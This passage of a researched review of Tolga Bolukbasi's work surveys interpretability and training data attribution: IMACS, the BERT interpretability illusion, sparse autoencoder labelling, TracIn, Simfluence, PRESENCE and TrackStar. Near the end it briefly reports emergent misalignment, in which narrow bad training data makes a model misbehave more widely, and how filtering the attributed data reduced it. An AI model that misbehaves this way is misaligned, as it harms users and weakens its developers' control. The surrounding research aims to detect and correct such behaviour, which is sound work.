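An attribution map explains one prediction, but a developer usually wants to understand thousands. *IMACS* (Schoop, Wedin and colleagues, 2022), on which Bolukbasi was fourth of five authors, collects the most influential pieces of many images, groups similar pieces together, and compares their scores in two models. To check the method, the team trained one flower classifier on normal photographs and another on a set in which half the sunflowers carried a watermark. Each was over 90% accurate on its own kind of test image. On test images where half of every type of flower had the watermark, the second model's accuracy was only 79.6%, against 95.1% for the first. IMACS grouped the watermarks separately, and they scored high only in the second model, sometimes higher than parts of the sunflowers.

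Bolukbasi also helped build two open-source tools for investigating models without writing much code. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes the first, which lets a user change a person's age in a census record and see whether the predicted income changes, find the most similar record with a different prediction, or compare error rates between groups. The Language Interpretability Tool, which Tenney, Wexler and colleagues presented in 2020, does similar things for text. A user can highlight influential words, edit a sentence, and compare two models side by side. In one example, a model correctly matched "he" to a male-dominated occupation 83% of the time, but "she" only 37.5% of the time.

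### Reading a neuron from its strongest examples

BERT, which Google released in 2018, turns each token of a sentence into a vector that also depends on the surrounding words. Each number in the vector is the activation of one neuron. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers commonly run many sentences through the model, sort them by activation, and read the ones at the top. If those sentences have something in common, researchers take that to be the neuron's meaning. *DECODE* (2026) gives examples of this reasoning. A unit that responds to "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to represent mathematics, and one that responds to "freind" and "adress" seems to represent typing errors.

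*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) tests whether such an interpretation still holds when the sentences change. Bolukbasi, Adam Pearce and Ann Yuan were equal first authors, and their four co-authors included Viégas and Wattenberg. The team used four datasets: questions from the website Quora, questions paired with passages that may answer them, Wikipedia, and a collection of books. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so the last two datasets resembled its training data.

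For each neuron, annotators read the sentences that activated it most in each dataset and noted any pattern they saw. A neuron often seemed to stand for something simple in one dataset and something else in another. On average, a neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets, though it should have had only one if it had a single simple meaning. The team called this an interpretability illusion. It also appeared for linear combinations of neurons, which are directions in the embedding space like the gender direction of 2016, so choosing a better direction than a single neuron does not necessarily avoid the illusion.

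#### Why the patterns appear

Bolukbasi and his co-authors considered three explanations for the illusion. One is that each dataset covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and so occupies its own part of BERT's embedding space. Another is that sentences close together in that space tend to have similar meanings. The third is that annotators make mistakes, since people can find a theme in almost any short list. They attributed the illusion mainly to the first two.

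A geographical example shows how these two causes work together. The northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking, and the northernmost villages in Finland are partly Sámi-speaking. Someone who had looked only at Italy might conclude that latitude measures how German a place is. The northernmost Italian towns share a language because they are close together, and the easternmost towns would have something in common for the same reason. Similarly, the sentences furthest along a direction in one dataset are often close together, so they have a common theme even if the direction has no simple meaning. In another dataset, the sentences furthest along the same direction are different and may have a different theme.

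The team sorted apparent concepts into three kinds: those that hold only in a small neighborhood of the space, those that hold throughout one dataset, and those that hold across all the datasets. They found tentative evidence that the last kind, global concept directions, exists. They mainly advise testing any hypothesis about a neuron on several datasets before believing it.

This is good advice, and it requires little more than running the model on additional text. The extra text can refute a label more easily than confirm one, though, because a fifth dataset might reveal a new pattern. The count of 2.5 also depends on how annotators describe patterns. Two descriptions that look unrelated may be parts of a broader concept that nobody named, and the paper describes what the neurons encode as "something far more complex".

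### Automated explanations since 2021

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes what is now the standard explanation for neurons with several meanings: a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning.

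Researchers label these features with an automated version of the method that the BERT paper warned about. According to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), an autoencoder can have between 100,000 and 10 million features, too many to inspect by hand, so a language model reads the examples that activate each feature most and writes a short description. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes Anthropic's version, in which a language model then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This improves on the 2021 method because a description has to predict activations. But a description that is true only of one corpus can still score well if the other text comes from the same corpus.

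Some researchers have changed which examples the explainer reads. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave the explainer up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and tested the descriptions on separate articles. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) supports including weaker examples, since it found that only the most interpretable group of features stayed consistently interpretable over the whole range, while accuracy for the others fell sharply toward the weakest examples. *NeuronScope* (2026) replaces a neuron's single label with separate conditions, each of which can activate the neuron.

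The choice of corpus remains a problem. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites the BERT paper for the point that explanations depend on the data searched. It also cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues, in which the corpus and the choice of examples affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did. The features themselves can also depend on the data. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on unsuitable text often capture quirks of the dataset. Its own autoencoders were trained on text that the model had generated itself.

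In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction as strongly as possible, instead of searching a corpus for such text. In one test, which used directions built from known concepts, a judge read eight texts and had to pick the right concept from ten. It succeeded 95.8% of the time with the generated texts and 61.4% with the best matches from a corpus of 10 million tokens. However, the generated texts were less varied than corpus examples, and an automated explainer wrote worse descriptions of autoencoder features from them. For the problem Bolukbasi and his co-authors found, the variety of the texts matters more than how strongly they activate a neuron, because the neuron's other meanings may appear only in other kinds of text.

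Chen's own experiments concern the scores. In a common test on Neuronpedia, a website that stores feature explanations, a language model judges whether the marked words in a short text fit the description. The texts that activate the feature are nearly always cut so that the strongest word is in the middle. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle word is marked, without using the description, was right 97.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct which words had been marked, but a rule that only counts the marks depends less on that reconstruction and was right 96.9% of the time. The language models probably didn't rely on the middle-word cue, because they seldom followed it in the few cases where it was wrong. On ordinary text cut at random points, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it had the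 right description and 0.013 when it had another feature's. The descriptions do contain information, but a high score in the usual test is poor evidence of how much.

### Other interpretability illusions

Researchers have since used the phrase "interpretability illusion" for other errors. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) uses it for a simplified version of a model that matches the original on familiar data but not on new kinds of data. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use it for a problem with subspace activation patching. In this method, a researcher replaces the part of a model's activation that lies along one direction with its value from a different input, and checks whether the output changes. They showed that the output can change because the replacement switches on a normally dormant pathway,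 so the direction seems to carry information that the model does not ordinarily use there. The BERT illusion comes from reading too narrow a set of examples, and more datasets can expose it, whereas the patching illusion can arise even when the intervention has exactly the expected effect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition would also count good explanations as illusions, and that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated their method.

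## Tracing model outputs to training data, and the work at Google DeepMind (2022–2026)

From 2022, Bolukbasi published several papers on training data attribution, or estimating how much each training example influenced a particular model output. A developer could use it to find the training text that led a model to make a false statement, or to choose better text for the next model.

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. That takes far too much computation for a large model, so most methods estimate the influence from gradients. If the gradient for a query q (the output to explain) points the same way as the gradient for a training example z, a training step on z also lowers the loss on q, by approximately

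$$L_{\text{before}}(q)-L_{\text{after}}(q)\approx\eta\,\nabla L(q)\cdot\nabla L(z)$$

where η sets the size of the step. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up this product over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

The raw product favors examples with large gradients. Suppose each gradient has only two numbers, with (1, 0) for the query, (0.9, 0.1) for passage A and (3, 4) for passage B. The product is 0.9 for A and 3 for B, so B ranks first, although A points in almost the same direction as the query. Dividing every gradient by its length changes the scores to 0.99 for A and 0.6 for B, so A ranks first. Without this normalization, a few passages with very large gradients can rank at the top for many unrelated queries.

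### Fact tracing against text search (2022)

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training passages behind a fact that a language model states. Ekin Akyürek of MIT was the first author, and Bolukbasi was the second of seven.

To test a method, the researchers needed to know which passages had taught a model a fact. They further trained mT5, a multilingual language model, on sentences from encyclopedia abstracts, with labels for the facts in each sentence. They kept only the facts that the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, and used the sentences that state those facts as the correct answers.

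They compared TracIn, BM25, and a method that compares the model's internal embeddings. BM25 is a standard search formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words, and doesn't use the language model. Their main measure was mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage. It is 1 if a correct passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

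BM25 scored 0.78. TracIn reached 0.62 at best, the embeddings 0.64, and the two together 0.68. Without normalization, TracIn's best score fell by more than half. The test favored the attribution methods, since they only had to rank a few hundred candidates for each query, and those candidates always included every correct passage.

Akyürek and his co-authors suggested two reasons for BM25's lead. Real sentences about a fact tend to use the same words as the query. Models also become saturated, meaning that once a model knows a fact well, its loss and gradient are close to zero, which leaves little for a gradient method to detect. They therefore made up facts about invented entities and varied the names, so that "entity-4" might appear elsewhere as "IV-entity". TracIn always ranked a correct passage first in this test, and 99.5% of its top ten passages were correct, compared with 52% for BM25.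 Gradients can evidently identify the source of a fact, but the experiment removed the shared wording and saturation that make this difficult with real text.

### Examples that overlap: Simfluence (2023)

TracIn treats influence as additive, so it estimates the effect of a group of examples by adding up their separate scores. This assumption fails when many examples contain the same information. Some methods divide the credit so finely that each example looks unimportant, and others give it all to whichever example came first.

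Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, replaced the score with a simulator that predicts the loss on a test example after every step of a training run. Bolukbasi was the last of six authors and one of the three lead contributors. Their simulator uses the equation

$$L_t=\alpha L_{t-1}+\beta$$

where α and β depend on the training examples in step t. Suppose two examples teach the same thing, and each has α = 0.5 and β = 0. A loss of 100 falls to 50 after the first and to 25 after the second. The second example removes only half as much loss because it came second, which an additive score cannot express.

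The simulator learns α and β from records of earlier training runs. For each task, Guu and his co-authors trained a language model 32 times on different selections of examples, fitted the simulator on 22 runs and tested it on the other 10. When the task was to choose the more plausible next sentence, the rank correlation between predicted and actual final losses was 0.89 for the simulator and 0.47 for TracIn. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.03.

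Much of the improvement came from using recorded losses instead of gradient estimates. On the next-sentence task, an additive simulator fitted to the recorded losses already reached 0.79. The results above also come from training only a small subset of the model's parameters. Training all of them gave correlations from 0.38 to 0.81.

Simfluence can't simulate examples that were absent from the earlier runs. It also misses facts that a model can only learn by combining examples. For instance, a model might learn that Paris is in Europe from one text that places Paris in France and another that places France in Europe. Because Simfluence needs many runs, it can't be used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, where a single run can take months.

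### Reweighting the training text: PRESENCE (2023)

In *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023), Megh Thakkar, Bolukbasi and colleagues used gradients to change pretraining while it was running. Bolukbasi was the second of six authors. Their method, PRESENCE, relies on self-influence, the dot product of an example's gradient with itself, which equals the gradient's squared length. Self-influence is 0.82 for passage A above and 25 for passage B. PRESENCE therefore uses the information about gradient length that normalization removes in fact tracing.

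A high self-influence score can mean that a text contains something new for the model to learn, or that it is noise. When the researchers shuffled the words of ordinary texts, their average self-influence score rose sharply. The researchers reasoned that novelty matters more early in training and noise matters more later. PRESENCE therefore gives more weight to high-scoring text for the first 100,000 steps and less for the remaining 900,000. To save computation, it uses the gradients of only two layers and weights groups of 128 texts instead of single texts.

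They tested two sizes of mT5 on tasks in many languages, after training on English examples of each task.

| Model | Question answering (XQuAD, F1 score) | Sentence pairs (XNLI, accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary training | 72.9 | 74.2 |
| Base, PRESENCE | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| Large, ordinary training | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| Large, PRESENCE | 77.8 | 78.5 |

With ordinary training, the large model did worse than the base model on both tasks. Something probably went wrong in its training, which used batches half the size, and the large model's impressive-looking improvement with PRESENCE may mostly have come from repairing that. The small gains for the base model are a more reliable guide to the method's effect. However, PRESENCE made training take 30% longer, and the comparison gave both models the same number of steps rather than the same computing time.

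### TrackStar: attribution across a whole pretraining corpus (2024)

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied attribution to thousands of a large model's outputs, searching all of the pretraining text. Earlier researchers had searched only a small part of the text used to pretrain large models, for fewer than a hundred outputs. Tyler Chang, then a student researcher at Google, was first author, and Bolukbasi was third of five. The team presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2025.

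The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, converts the gradient of each passage z into a shorter, corrected list of numbers, G(z), and does the same for the query. The influence is the product of the two lists after normalization:

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}\qquad\qquad I(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

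Dividing by √V is the optimizer correction. An optimizer is the program that turns gradients into parameter changes, and the one used here keeps an estimate, V, of each parameter's typical squared gradient. Without the correction, a few parameters whose gradients are always large could dominate the product.

P is a random projection that compresses the billions of numbers in a gradient to a list of 65,536, while roughly preserving the products between gradients. The team could then compute each passage's list once, store it and reuse it for every query. The stored lists for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

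R approximates the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. An exact Hessian for this model would have 8 billion rows and columns. R instead records which components of the compressed gradients tend to be large together, and multiplying by $R^{-1/2}$ shrinks the directions that many examples share. Chang and his co-authors calculated R partly from the test queries, because passages that merely resembled a query's template had been crowding out passages about the fact itself. All queries about location, for example, contain the words "is located in the following country".

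#### Passages that state a fact and passages that influence the answer

They tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, using a second language model to judge whether each retrieved passage supported the fact. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The last column below averages this increase over the top ten passages.

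| Method, searching all of C4 | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without R | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar without R or normalization | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |

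BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved had about two and a half times as much effect on the model. A separate test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, labeled with the facts they state, gave a similar result. Training on a sentence labeled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

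Many of the influential passages support an answer without stating it. For the place where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), TrackStar's first result was about a professor named Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed the city from his name. For the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the first result was about his birth in Amsterdam, from which a model could infer Dutch. Other results were irrelevant, such as an announcement for a comics podcast, which was the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded.

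The influence measure favors TrackStar somewhat, because TrackStar's gradient product also estimates the effect of one more training step. The measure also captures influence only on the finished model. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in pretraining, training on that passage again may have little effect by the end, so a low score doesn't show that the passage was unimportant. Chang and his co-authors suspected this kind of saturation for very common facts. They used the one-step test because retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without each passage was infeasible.

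TrackStar found more supporting passages for larger models and later in training. The team concluded that better models rely more on text that states a fact, though even the largest did not rely on such text entirely.

The Wikipedia test also exposed a weakness in the 2022 benchmark. *TRAK* (2023), which presents another gradient method, had used that benchmark and its short lists of candidates. In Chang and his co-authors' replication, TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 on the short lists but only 0.001 when searching every sentence. In the same test, the optimizer correction raised the score only from 0.290 to 0.295 once R was in use.

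Text search is better for checking a model's statement against a source, and it works on much larger collections. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that searches trillions of tokens of a model's training data in real time for word-for-word matches with its output. A match shows where the words occur in the data, but not whether that text caused the output.

### Later tests of attribution methods

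Retraining is feasible for small models, and Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used it to check TrackStar in *Bergson*. Bergson is an open-source library with the first public version of TrackStar. They retrained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 400 subsets of a dataset and compared the results with each method's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.18 for TrackStar and 0.26 for EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more closely and did not compress the gradients in this test. It was 0.98 for MAGIC, which works backwards through the entire training run.

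TrackStar's low score results partly from compression, and Quirke and her co-authors still recommend the method for very large datasets. MAGIC has to carry out the training run itself, so nobody can apply it to the pretraining of a finished model. But TrackStar's correlation of 0.18 is weak, which is a reason to be cautious about its ranking of individual passages.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures. They taught a model with 4 billion parameters invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and varied how many documents taught each fact. When the number rose from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%. TrackStar's share stayed below 35% throughout, while BM25 did well because each function had a distinctive name.

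They traced the problem to two ordinary design choices. The first is the standard loss, whose gradient for a token contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. If the model is 99% sure of the token that states the fact, this factor shrinks the token's gradient to a hundredth. Akyürek and his co-authors had described this saturation in 2022. The second is averaging over a whole document, which gives the few relevant tokens little weight among hundreds of irrelevant ones. Chang and his co-authors had suspected something similar when TrackStar retrieved long, repetitive pages.

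Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using a different loss, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. TrackStar then found 35 percentage points more of the right documents on average. They also tested the new loss on the real facts from the 2022 benchmark, by deleting the documents that a method ranked highest and retraining the model. Accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with TRAK's original ranking and by 40% with the new loss. They didn't report this deletion test for TrackStar, but the result suggests that earlier comparisons with BM25 understated how well gradient methods can work. Yu and colleagues note that BM25 trails gradient methods on *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that also covers uses such as choosing training data and detecting toxic text.

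Broad habits are harder to trace than facts. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove traits that the open language model OLMo had picked up in fine-tuning, such as using bold text or telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several attribution methods to find the responsible examples, deleted them and retrained the model, often with very little effect. One likely reason is the redundancy that motivated Simfluence, since thousands of other examples may teach the same habit. Filtering has worked on a narrower problem, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model misbehave more widely. In an experiment described by Quirke and colleagues, removing the data that Bergson identified reduced the misbehavior about as much as a leading classifier of harmful text did.

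In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (November 2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues propose a more practical standard. They argue that attribution should help developers find general properties of useful text, and that developers should test those properties on new data against simpler ways of choosing text. Each approach should get the same total computation, counting any used for attribution. The paper has no new experiments, and they state that their position fails if attribution doesn't win such comparisons.

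By that standard, the evidence for PRESENCE is incomplete, because the ordinary models did not get the extra 30% of training time. Its two-stage design fits better with the argument of Matlin and colleagues, who stress that a text's value depends on what the model has already learned. The examples that influenced a model most in the past are therefore not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. This also limits how far a developer can rely on a TrackStar ranking when choosing data for another model.

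### Position at Google DeepMind

The 2022 fact-tracing paper lists Bolukbasi's affiliation as Google Research, and the late 2023 PRESENCE paper as Google DeepMind. The TrackStar slides for the 2025 conference are labelled "PAIR, Google DeepMind", so his team was part of DeepMind by then. More recent profile text, copied without a date on other websites, describes him as working on data quality for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, in DeepMind's Language Team. He is listed among the many authors on Google's Gemini reports, which do not specify his contribution.

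On his own page, Bolukbasi writes that he works on "interpretability and model understanding for large language and multimodal models". He lists attribution to features and training examples, counterfactual analysis (asking how an output would change if something else changed), and concepts in embedding spaces. He doesn't discuss AI risk there.
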